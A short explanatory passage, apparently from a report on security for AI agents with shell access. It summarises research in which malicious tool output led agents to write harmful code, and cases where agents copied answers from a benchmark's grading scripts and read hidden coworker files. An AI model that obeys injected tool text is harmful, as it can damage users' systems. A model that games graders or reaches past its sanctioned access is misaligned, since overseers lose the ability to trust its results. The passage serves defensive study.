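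Isolation also can't prevent a script from misusing what it is allowed to access. Felendler and colleagues found that false or malicious text from a tool could lead an agent to write harmful code, and that several of their attacks worked entirely inside the sandbox. They recommend checking the code before it runs, limiting and monitoring it while it runs, and checking its results and error messages before the agent reads them. These defences stopped every attack the researchers demonstrated, but the tests didn't include attackers who knew about the defences and could adapt to them.

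Agents can misuse a shell even without an attacker. While Mak and colleagues were developing their experiment, some agents with a shell found the benchmark's public grading scripts and copied the answers. Others read the files that defined their simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers for information. The researchers blocked access to the grading scripts and encrypted the coworker files before the runs they report. They recommend a shell for organisations that can isolate it, and scripts limited to an approved list of tools for those whose security or compliance rules require such a list.
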